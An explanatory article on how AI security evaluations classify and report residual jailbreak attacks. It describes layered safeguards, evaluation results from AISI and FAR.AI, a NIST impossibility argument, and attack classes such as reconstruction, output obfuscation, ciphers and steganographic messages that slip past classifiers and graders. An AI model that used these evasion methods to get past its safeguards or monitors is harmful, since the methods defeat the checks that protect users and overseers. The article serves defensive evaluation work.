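# How AI security evaluations report the kinds of attack that still succeed after defences

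## How AI models are defended and how the defences are tested

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. To find and close ways around the safeguards, testers attack the model as someone trying to misuse it would, a practice called red-teaming. When testers red-team a well-defended model, most attacks usually fail, but a few still work. A weakness that someone can still exploit with the tested defences in place is called a residual vulnerability.

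### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school tells its quiz assistant never to give pupils the answers. A pupil asks for them and the assistant refuses. The pupil then asks for a marking guide for the teacher, and the assistant writes one that includes the answers. The pupil has asked for the same content in a form that doesn't trigger the refusal.

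Most jailbreaks work only on a narrow set of requests. Testers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker who has one can ask follow-up questions freely. Evaluators differ on how many requests count as "most". The British government's AI Security Institute sets a fairly demanding standard. The universal jailbreaks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) work across a range of malicious requests and extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

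In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the instructions make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to turn a web recipe into a shopping list. The page contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI reader to recommend the author's cookbook, and the shopping list includes an advertisement for it. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, this attack is aimed at the user, who may never find out about it.

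### The layers of a defended system

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. This layer has improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers still have to stop the remaining attempts, about one in twelve.

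Trained refusals also depend heavily on how the user frames a request. The London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 questions that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered to 134 models, and all but two gave useful help, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Users who stated a terrorist purpose got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers.

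A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example. An input classifier reads the request before the main model does, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user does. Systems respond to a block in different ways. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable for the general public and Claude Mythos for vetted users, with stricter safeguards on Fable. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the system card for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the public model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the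 classifiers detect such work and pass it to Opus 4.8.

Classifiers miss some attacks and block some benign requests, and a developer who wants fewer missed attacks has to accept more blocked benign requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign work. Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust.

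A third layer of defence uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. These numbers represent what the model is reading and writing. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. Probes are appealing because activations may reflect a harmful meaning even when the wording looks innocent. OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6.

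These defences can still miss an attacker who spreads a project over many harmless-looking requests. *SoK*, a survey of external defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts them partly by how much they examine at once: single words or word fragments, a whole prompt or answer, or a whole conversation. Some developers now examine more than one conversation. For Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, and it widened what its monitoring covers for high-risk users.

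The outermost layer of defence acts on users rather than text. A developer can ban an account, investigate suspicious use afterwards, or restrict the riskiest abilities to customers who have verified their identity. It can also treat some accounts more strictly without closing them. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those with both harmless and harmful applications, from users whom its systems have flagged. A tester whose account stays open no matter how many alerts it triggers is attacking a weaker system than a member of the public would face, which affects how the test results should be read. Evaluators record such conditions in a threat model, which states their assumptions about who attacks and with what access, skill, time and money.

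Wang and colleagues put the combined logic of the layers into a formula. Let P be the attacker's prompt, R the model's response and G the harmful goal. An attack on a model with an input classifier succeeds only if

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Assess is the classifier's verdict on the prompt and Judge says whether the response really serves the goal. With an output classifier, Assess applies to R. So the attacker has to defeat the classifier and the model's own training with the same attempt. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and the misses had nothing to do with each other, two layers together would miss one in a hundred. In practice the misses do overlap, and an attacker will search for the overlap. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a capable model conversing in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. There a more capable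 model makes the system easier to attack.

Every layer of defence outside the model also depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run a copy without classifiers or an account that the developer could suspend. Removing the trained refusals takes only basic techniques and few resources, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models with their refusals removed, and all of them failed.

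### Who tests, and where the results appear

Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI runs automated attackers against each new model, along with regression tests, which replay every jailbreak from earlier testing periods to check that the fixes still work. Outsiders test models through bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a working attack, and through contracts with specialist firms. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming and bounty work on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak.

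Developers give two government bodies access that the public lacks: AISI, which had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which relays an update from OpenAI, says this access includes non-public tools and design details, and versions of the system configured for the test. In return, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or to changes in policies and classifiers. Independent testers, such as the research organisation FAR.AI, can also rank companies against each other, which a company's own tests cannot do.

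Results come out in three main places. Developers publish their findings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards and usually appear on the day of release. Academic groups and some company teams write papers. The institutes publish reports and shorter posts; AISI lists dozens on its website, including a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Most readers learn of these findings through the press, where it is easy to confuse a test of safeguards with a test of ability. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the safeguards were switched off for that exercise. It therefore showed what the models can do, but did not test how hard it would be for a customer to make them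 do it.

### Why some attacks nearly always remain

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its trends report also contains the best-known evidence that defences are improving. AISI looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, and the model then complied with 98% of the requests. Breaking the newer model took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new and complex attack, after which the model complied with 89%. But the comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI adds that compliance is not the same as risk, since a compliant answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand.

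The same report also found much weaker protection in other cases. One model that withstood attack for five hours on biological misuse failed after 10 minutes on another kind of malicious request. An open-weight model lasted 20 minutes. More capable models were not much more resistant. When AISI compared models' scores on a test of hard science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend on how much work a company puts into building and testing its defences.

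The figures from 2026 are harder to compare, so they cannot be used to extend the 40-fold figure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It drew out prohibited content on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. In June, AISI found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the attack to multi-step actions with software tools, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. SC Media quotes AISI's warning that these times come from a compressed test with newly adapted methods and should not be compared with its results for other models.

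*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measured how much money, rather than how many hours, it takes to jailbreak a model, and tested four models under identical conditions. The cost of reliably getting a model to help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack varied more than a hundredfold. Jailbreaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and Grok cost only $24 in its weakest domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That is a good result for the two models, but it doesn't show what an attacker with more to spend would find.

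In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, published an argument that some attacks will always get past AI models' defences, however much engineering goes into them. Its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev holds that no finite set of guardrails, his word for safeguards, is robust against every adaptive attack, meaning every attack designed against the particular defence in place. The proof draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

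*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats all the safeguards together as one checker, C. For a statement T and a candidate proof p, C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The paper's theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T with C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
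2. Pick a large number n, and let T be the statement that every program which prints the forbidden prompt x is longer than n. Only finitely many programs are as short as n, and each prints at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many x.
3. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. Then a simple program could search through all prompts and all proofs, stop at the first verified case and print that x. Such a program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n.
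4. A program shorter than n would then print x, although T says that none does. So the checker can never verify T.

A second version covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length.

The step from this theorem to jailbreaks is weaker than the theorem. The truth that the checker misses concerns the length of computer programs. The derivation assumes that the prompt x is in the set the policy blocks, and nothing in it forces a filter to let x through. A filter that blocked every prompt would be finite and would stop every jailbreak, though the product would be useless. The conclusion can therefore hold only for safeguards that must also let ordinary requests pass, and the theorem does not include that condition. Vassilev's informal reasons are more persuasive. People can express the same intention in endless ways, a request can be ambiguous even to a careful reader, and there are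 far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't give attackers a method, or show how rare the surviving attacks are or how much skill they take. Repairs are still useful, because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. NIST advises continuous red-teaming, updating safeguards with the results, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. By that standard, a model that resists until an attacker has spent $14,000 is much better defended than one that can be broken for $24, even if neither is unbreakable.

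## What counts as a residual attack class

A list of remaining attacks is difficult to interpret unless the reader knows which attackers the evaluators had in mind. An attack that costs $14,000 is a serious weakness if the defence has to stop a well-funded group, but it hardly matters if the defence only has to stop curious teenagers. Evaluators of ordinary IT products had this problem long before language models existed, and they dealt with it by specifying the attacker in the definition of a residual vulnerability.

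### Residual vulnerabilities in IT security

The Common Criteria (2017) are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to operating systems. An evaluation starts from a written statement of what the product has to protect, against which threats, and in what surroundings people will use it. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to violate the product's security requirements in some environment. The standard sorts vulnerabilities partly by how sure the evaluator is and partly by who could use them:

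- A potential vulnerability is one that the evaluator suspects, because there is a conceivable line of attack, but has not confirmed.
- An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker can use in the product's intended surroundings.
- A residual vulnerability is one that nobody can exploit in those surroundings as the evaluators expect them to be, but that an attacker with greater "attack potential" than they anticipate could use.

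Evaluators grade attack potential, and FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's IT certification body, lists five grades: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. If a product has to resist Basic attackers, a flaw that a Basic attacker can use is exploitable, and the product has missed its target. A flaw that takes an Enhanced-Basic attacker is residual, and the evaluator reports it. FMV does not ask evaluators to report flaws that take a Moderate attacker or better, because they typically don't recognise the hardest ones. The list of residual vulnerabilities therefore covers only one grade above the level tested, and a short list is not evidence that the product resists stronger attackers.

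The evaluator doesn't have to try these attacks either. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), an evaluator can class a flaw as residual by judging that the assumed attacker couldn't exploit it.

In AI evaluation, "residual" usually means something close to the opposite of its Common Criteria meaning. It describes an attack that has already worked for at least one tester, like those listed under "Remaining vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post from January 2026. Under the Common Criteria, such an attack is exploitable if the expected attacker could manage it, and residual only if it takes someone stronger. An IT product with only residual vulnerabilities has therefore passed its test.

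AI reports still need one part of the older definition, the expected attacker. But that definition works best when the difficulty of an attack stays fairly constant, and with jailbreaks it often doesn't. An expert may need hours to find a jailbreak that anyone can reuse in minutes once it is public. That is why the older of the two models in AISI's biological comparison took 10 minutes to jailbreak. IT evaluators have some protection against such changes, because the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security wants them to search public vulnerability databases again before the final report. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a set of rules for companies that sell cloud services to the US government, is stricter. Unless providers have evidence to the contrary, they must assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw.

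The 2017 definitions may no longer be official, because the current edition of the same standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), revised the terminology. It also warns that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties it covered and the methods it used. This warning applies equally well to AI models.

### Residual risk

Risk managers use a similar term, *residual risk*, to mean something different. The main definition in NIST's glossary is the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. Risk combines how likely a threat is to come true with how much damage it would do. Residual risk is an amount that someone has to estimate, while a residual vulnerability is a particular flaw that a tester can demonstrate.

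Vulnerability and risk can change independently. A model may have no known vulnerabilities and still carry considerable risk because nobody has looked very hard for them. The jailbreak that AISI found for Claude Fable 5 in June is a vulnerability, but how much risk it adds depends on who would use it and for what. Account bans reduce risk by removing some of the people who would exploit a flaw, without fixing the flaw itself. Closing nine flaws out of ten may reduce risk by much less than nine tenths, since attackers can switch to the one that remains.

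A second definition in the NIST entry is stricter about timing and defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the organisation has documented its responses and carried them out. Under this definition, a developer who has announced a repair but not installed it has not reduced residual risk.

### Where the tested system ends

Whether a weakness is residual also depends on which defences the evaluators count as part of the system. When OpenAI had experts test the biological safeguards of GPT-5.5, sustained jailbreaking made the model itself fail. A separate classifier then caught the relevant high-priority jailbreaks, and in the launch version the safeguards as a whole blocked every severe jailbreak that the testers had found and verified. The weakness is therefore residual if the system under test is the model alone, but not if it is the product that customers use, because there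 the attacker gets nothing.

Both descriptions are valid, but a reader has to know which one applies. The Common Criteria allow evaluators to test part of a product, provided that nobody misrepresents the result as an evaluation of the whole. With AI models, a press report about a bypass of the bare model can make the product look weaker than it is, while a claim that the product blocks an attack can make the model look safer than it is, which matters if the developer later offers the same model somewhere without the classifier.

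In a more extreme case, OpenAI deliberately removed some defences. It gave AISI and CAISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, so that they could measure what the model could do. Like AISI's exercise on the simulated company network, this tested ability, so harmful answers from that version are not residual vulnerabilities.

### Five states of a known attack

After testers make an attack work, it can end up in any of five states. Reports often fail to distinguish these states, particularly by using words like "addressed" or "mitigated" for several of them.

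| State | What has happened | Is it residual? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The attack works, and nobody has repaired the defence. | Yes |
| Repaired and retested | The developer changed the defence, and the attack failed when testers tried it on the version that customers use. | No, as far as the retest went |
| Repaired but not retested | The developer changed the defence, but nobody has tried the attack on the version that customers use. | Unknown; a careful reader assumes yes |
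| Accepted | The developer knows that the attack works and has decided to live with it. | Yes |
| Outside the defence's purpose | The attack obtains something that the developer never meant this defence to block. | No, though another defence may need to stop it |

A developer decides when an open attack becomes an accepted one, and can put off that decision for as long as its claim to be working on a fix is believable. FedRAMP sets a deadline by requiring providers to label a flaw "accepted" if they have not fully mitigated or repaired it within 192 days of evaluating it, or do not intend to. The provider's report to government customers must then explain why, and state whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit the flaw and how badly it could affect a government agency, on a scale from N1 to N5. The rules apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. Under a similar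 rule for AI developers, a jailbreak still not fully fixed seven months after it was evaluated would count as accepted, even if the developer planned to fix it.

It can be reasonable to accept an attack that still succeeds. The attack may require a stronger attacker than the defence has to stop, which is what the Common Criteria call residual, or the repair may block too much benign work, a trade-off Anthropic faced with Fable 5.1. The label adds a reason for accepting the attack that others can check.

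A distinction from the Common Criteria helps explain the difference between the two repaired states. A countermeasure is sufficient if it would stop the threat when working as claimed, and correct if it does work as claimed. A developer can argue on paper that a repair is sufficient, but only a test can show that it is correct. A safeguard made of trained models can easily fail in practice even if its design is sound.

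The last state is the easiest to abuse. Some apparent failures do fall outside a safeguard's purpose. For example, the weapons classifiers that Anthropic tested for its January post cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a prompt that gets the model to insult someone hasn't defeated them. The boundary is harder to draw in cybersecurity. OpenAI's outside advisers on GPT-5.5 wanted much authorised research into software flaws to remain available, including reproducing crashes and checking that repairs work. They thought some more advanced work was too sensitive for the general public but important for verified defenders. Whether an answer counts as a safeguard failure can therefore depend on who receives it.

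A developer who decides what is in scope after seeing the results can exclude nearly any bypass. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the requirements are part of the document that evaluators test against, and a weakness counts as a vulnerability only in relation to them. AI evaluators can get the same protection by setting the list of forbidden requests before the attacks begin, as they did in the GPT-5.5 test, where OpenAI supplied the malicious queries.

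### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

That test also produced an attack whose status is easy to misread. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version left AISI unable to verify whether the final safeguards worked.

So the jailbreak belongs in the third row of the table, for attacks that were repaired but not retested by the people who found them. Even "repaired" slightly overstates what OpenAI reports, which is that it updated the safeguards after the finding, not that any of the updates stops this jailbreak.

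In the next paragraph of the card, OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Those campaigns were a separate programme of external red-teaming, which OpenAI lists under its own heading. The result is good evidence about the jailbreaks those testers found. It would cover AISI's jailbreak only if one of them had independently found the same one, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone did. A hurried reader could mistake this result for the missing retest and conclude that every known jailbreak had failed against the final product.

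If AISI had tried its jailbreak on the faulty version, a failure might have been due to the fault, and a success might not have carried over to the launch version. The Common Criteria deal with this problem by tying each evaluation to particular configurations, all of which must meet the requirements. A safeguard stack with several classifiers and different rules for different users has many possible configurations, and a retest applies only to the one tested.

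For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and retests. If it does this every time, reported jailbreaks should end up in the second row. But this describes a general practice, so readers still need the result for a particular jailbreak to know its state.

### What makes a group of attacks a class

An attack class is a group of attacks that succeed for the same reason, so one repair should stop them all. A tester who finds a hundred prompts that work may therefore have found fewer than a hundred problems. In the quiz example, one pupil got the answers by asking for a teacher's marking guide. Suppose another asks for a sample script that would earn full marks. These requests belong to the same class because both work for the same reason, which is that the assistant refuses only when someone asks for the answers outright. If the school made the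 assistant check every reply for quiz answers, both would fail.

A class of attacks is most useful when it covers the attacks that a single repair would affect. For attacks on AI models, "prompts that fool a classifier" would be too wide to guide a repair, and "prompts containing this exact sentence" would be so narrow that a repair achieved almost nothing. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses "class" in its catalogue of software weaknesses for a middle level, more specific than a "pillar" and more general than a "base" weakness. One of its classes, uncontrolled resource consumption, covers any program that lets someone use too much of a resource, whatever the programming language.

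People have sorted attacks on language models by at least four principles, and some work better than others for a given purpose.

Evaluations most commonly sort attacks by surface technique, meaning what the prompt looks like. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) lists several familiar techniques, such as altering the characters in a word, giving the model a persona and presenting a harmful request as research. Sorting this way is quick because a tester only has to read the prompt, but it is a poor guide to repairs. A persona and a fake research project look different, but both may work because the model gives too much weight to the story around a request, so one repair might stop both. Prompts that look alike can also need separate repairs. For example, one prompt with altered characters might get past a word filter, while another might get past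 the model's own training.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju prefer to group attacks by the component that fails. Their framework has four checkpoints, which come from crossing two distinctions:

| | Literal: the words themselves | Intent: what the words are for |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the request | Does the request contain forbidden terms? | Is the request harmful despite its framing? |
| Output: the answer | Does the answer contain forbidden terms? | Would the answer help someone do harm? |

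They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored answers on four levels, so a response that refused but leaked part of the harmful content counted as a partial success. On this weighted measure, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against the input-literal checkpoint and 72% to 79% of the time against the two output checkpoints. Results broken down by checkpoint are more useful to a developer deciding what to work on next than a list of the personas and spellings used in attacks.

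But the checkpoints are a hypothesis about how these products work. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested the products as ordinary customers would, and the companies keep the details of their defences private. The researchers assigned each technique to a checkpoint when they designed it, and they could not see which component let it through. Any harmful answer that reaches the user has also passed every other checkpoint. A high success rate for "output" techniques might therefore mean that the output checks are weak, that the input checks missed the same requests, or that one of the supposed checks does not exist.

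Developers can more confidently sort attacks by which component failed, since they know what the components are. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges how risky each answer is and blocks the riskiest. An attack can succeed because the reasoning model misjudges an answer, or because the fast classifier never passes the conversation on. Users would see the same result in both cases, but improving the reasoning model can only help with the first.

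A third principle is to classify attacks by the cause of failure. Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in 2023, which Dhahbi and Thimmaraju summarise. With competing objectives, the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe, and the attacker strengthens the first. With mismatched generalisation, the model can do something in a domain that its safety training never covered. These explanations suggest different repairs, but each is so broad that a single repair is unlikely to deal with every attack under it. They also explain only why trained refusals fail, and trained refusals are just one layer of a modern system.

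The fourth principle is the access an attack needs. A 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues, also summarised by Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, separates white-box attacks, which require access to the model's internals or the ability to train it further, from black-box attacks, which require only the ability to send prompts. Knowing the access required helps the evaluator identify who could carry out an attack, which is essential to the threat model and to deciding whether a weakness is residual at all. Access does little to define a class, however, because two black-box attacks may have nothing in common except that both use prompts.

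The second and third principles work best together for deciding what to repair. The evaluator names the component that failed and the information it could not access.

### Reconstruction and output obfuscation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines two classes in roughly this way. The researchers work at Anthropic and had been attacking the company's previous generation of classifiers. In that system, neither the input classifier nor the output classifier could see what the other saw.

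Reconstruction attacks hide a request from the input classifier by splitting it into pieces within a longer, mostly harmless text. The classifier receives every piece but doesn't detect the request they form when the model puts them together.

Output obfuscation attacks hide the meaning of the answer from the output classifier. The attacker gets the model to disguise what it writes, for example by replacing the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones. The classifier receives the whole answer but not the part of the conversation that establishes what the words stand for.

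Reconstruction alone is often not enough, because it gets a harmful request to the model but the answer may be in plain language, which the output classifier can still block. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers added output obfuscation when they needed it. MITRE calls this a chain, in which one weakness opens the way to another. If testers record a combined attack as a success for both classes, they count one event twice. If they record it only under reconstruction, their list omits the weakness in the output classifier. Repairing either classifier would break the chain, but an attacker who already knows how to get past the other would then need only one new technique. FedRAMP tells providers to consider such chains when they evaluate a flaw, including how it interacts with earlier flaws that they have already mitigated.

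The division into two classes is also debatable. Output obfuscation, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, includes some disguises that make sense only to a reader who has seen the request, and others, such as standard computer encodings, that anyone who recognises them can read. A classifier that misses the second kind needs to be better at decoding outputs. Better decoding may not help with the first kind, because the information needed to understand the output is in the request. By the one-repair test, output obfuscation is therefore two classes.

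Some output obfuscation may belong in the same class as reconstruction. Anthropic attributes part of the old system's vulnerability to judging requests and answers separately, when the attacks worked by linking the two. Its main response was a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. If that classifier stops both reconstruction and context-dependent obfuscation, then by the definition above they are one class, and its cause is that no classifier saw the whole conversation. The published names are convenient and describe what the attacker does, but a developer with a different arrangement of classifiers might have good reason to divide the same attacks differently.

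Attacks in the same class can also differ greatly in how much damage they do. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that both combined fragments with disguised answers, and one reduced the model's ability much more than the other. A reader can therefore learn from a class's name what to repair, but very little about how urgent the repair is.

### Whether a repair closes a class

Suppose the school repairs its quiz assistant by blocking the phrase "marking guide". The staff try the original request again and it fails, so under the table of states the attack counts as repaired and retested. But a pupil who asks for a sample script that would earn full marks still gets the answers, because the repair blocked only one example of the attack class.

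The same thing can happen less obviously when a developer trains a classifier on known attacks. The classifier may learn what the attacks have in common, or it may learn accidental features of the examples, such as their length or a repeated phrase. Either way, it would block every known example, so the developer can find out which it learned only by testing it on attacks that were not used in the repair.

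Testers can withhold some attacks from the developer to check whether a repair also stops attacks the developer has not seen. Suppose they know 20 attacks in a class and give the developer 10. After the repair, those 10 all fail, but 4 of the 10 withheld attacks (40%) still work. If the testers had handed over all 20 and then replayed them, they might have reported that the repair blocked 100% of known attacks.

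Even the withheld attacks were written before the repair. A harder test is to tell skilled testers what has changed and ask them to write new variants, called adaptive attacks. If the repair withstands these, there is much better reason to think it has closed the class, at least against testers with that skill and that much time.

Developers often publish evidence from the easier test, which is whether defences stop attacks they have already seen. OpenAI reports that later versions of the GPT-5.5 safeguards were more robust against "previously observed jailbreak strategies". A strategy is broader than a single prompt, so this may include some variation in wording, but OpenAI's account does not mention variants that were new to the company. Its regression tests have the same limit, because they can show that an old fix still works but not that every attack in the class now fails.

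Cunningham and colleagues come closer to the harder test. They ran a bounty programme in which people devised new attacks on an intermediate version of the redesigned classifiers, and no participant found one jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak for the final version, which also uses probes.

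The footnote doesn't specify which class the experts' jailbreaks belonged to. If they were new forms of reconstruction or output obfuscation, the redesign had made those classes harder to exploit without closing them, and the developer should keep working on the same repair. If they succeeded for some other reason, the redesign may have closed both classes, and the developer needs to work on a different weakness. To decide what to do next, a defender needs to know the class as well as the fact that experts still found universal jailbreaks.

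### What an average over classes hides

The way evaluators group attacks also affects their headline numbers. For example, a model might face ten attack classes, with 100 attempts in each. If 60 attempts succeed, all in one class, the attack success rate is 6% over all 1,000 attempts and 60% within that class.

An attacker who learns which class is weak will keep using it and succeed 60% of the time, whereas one who chose a class at random for each attempt would succeed about 6% of the time. If the attempts are independent, three tries in the weak class give a chance of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of at least one success, compared with 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%, for three tries at the average rate.

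It also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. In each row below, the weak class succeeds 60% of the time and every other class fails completely:

| Test set | Attempts in the weak class | Attempts in other classes | Successes | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak class only | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Ten classes, 100 attempts each | 100 | 900 | 60 | 6% |
| Twenty classes, 100 attempts each | 100 | 1,900 | 60 | 3% |
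| Ten classes, few attempts in the weak one | 10 | 990 | 6 | 0.6% |

A developer could move from the first row to the last without repairing anything or being dishonest. Old attacks that no longer work are easy to collect and run automatically, so they tend to fill up a test set, while a newly discovered attack may exist in only a handful of versions.

The pooled rate would also be the same for a model on which all ten classes succeed 6% of the time. That model may need ten repairs, while this one needs only one. But an attacker who finds the gap in this model can succeed easily, whereas no choice of attack class would succeed more than 6% of the time per attempt on the other.

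Real results show the same pattern less starkly. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju report a weighted success rate of 52.7% across all tests, well above the 13% they found at the input-literal checkpoint and well below the 72% to 79% at the output checkpoints. They also rank the three models by pooled rate, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.8%, GPT-5 at 55.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5%. A customer choosing between the models can use that ranking, with some caution because it depends on the mix of attacks tested. An engineer at any of the three companies would learn more from the rates for each checkpoint.

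Reporting a rate for each class solves most of this, provided that the classes are well drawn. If testers merged the weak class in the first example with four of the strong ones, they would report 12% for one group and 0% for the other, and the weakness would look modest again. The 60% may itself combine two attacks with different causes. If testers tried each one 50 times, one might succeed every time and the other only 10 times. A defender who saw only the 60% might conclude that the safeguard sometimes stops any attack in the class, when it never stops one of the two.

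## Encoded and hidden messages, and why their success is easily misreported

An average over attack classes can hide a weakness, and the success rate of a single attack can also be wrong, especially when the attacker disguises the request or the answer. The attack may seem to fail only because the tester cannot read the harmful answer it produced. It may also actually fail because the model couldn't interpret the request, in which case the defence didn't stop it.

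### Kinds of disguise

The main kinds of disguise differ in whether an observer can tell that a message has a hidden meaning, and in whether the observer can read that meaning without having seen the request.

Encodings and ciphers both produce text that is visibly not ordinary prose. An encoding, such as Morse code, follows a public rule, and anyone who knows the rule can read the result. Reading a cipher's output also requires a key. An attacker may give the model the key in the request, where a classifier that examines only the answer won't see it.

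In an agreed substitution, ordinary words stand for other things. Suppose a pupil tells the quiz assistant that "red" means true and "blue" means false, and asks it to describe a striped flag. The description reveals the answers only to a reader who has seen the pupil's message. A metaphor works the same way, but with a looser rule for what the words stand for.

Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking content, as a spy might write in invisible ink between the lines of a letter. An observer who reads every visible word still has no reason to suspect a second message. A substitution that leaves no odd wording also fits this description, so substitution and steganography overlap.

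| Disguise | Can an observer see that there is a hidden meaning? | Can the observer read it without the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Yes | Yes, by knowing the public rule |
| Cipher | Yes | Only with the key, or by breaking the cipher |
| Agreed substitution or metaphor | Often not | Usually not |
| Steganography | No, if it works | Only by knowing where and how to look |

A classifier may miss a good steganographic message even if it can recognise the common encodings and has access to the request, because nothing in the text looks suspicious. Detecting the message may require evidence beyond the text, such as the model's activations.

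Researchers use the terms "cipher" and "steganographic" loosely. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, count standard encodings as ciphers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) uses "steganographic" for any attack that hides harmful intent in benign-looking examples, and notes that other AI safety work defines the word differently. Some of the attacks it tests produce visibly scrambled text, which is not steganography in the narrower sense. A detection rate for "steganographic attacks" may therefore be a poor measure of how well a defence detects messages that nobody can see.

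### Answers that the grader cannot read

Evaluators often use another language model to grade whether each answer is harmful. If the grader cannot decode a harmful answer, it records no harm, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

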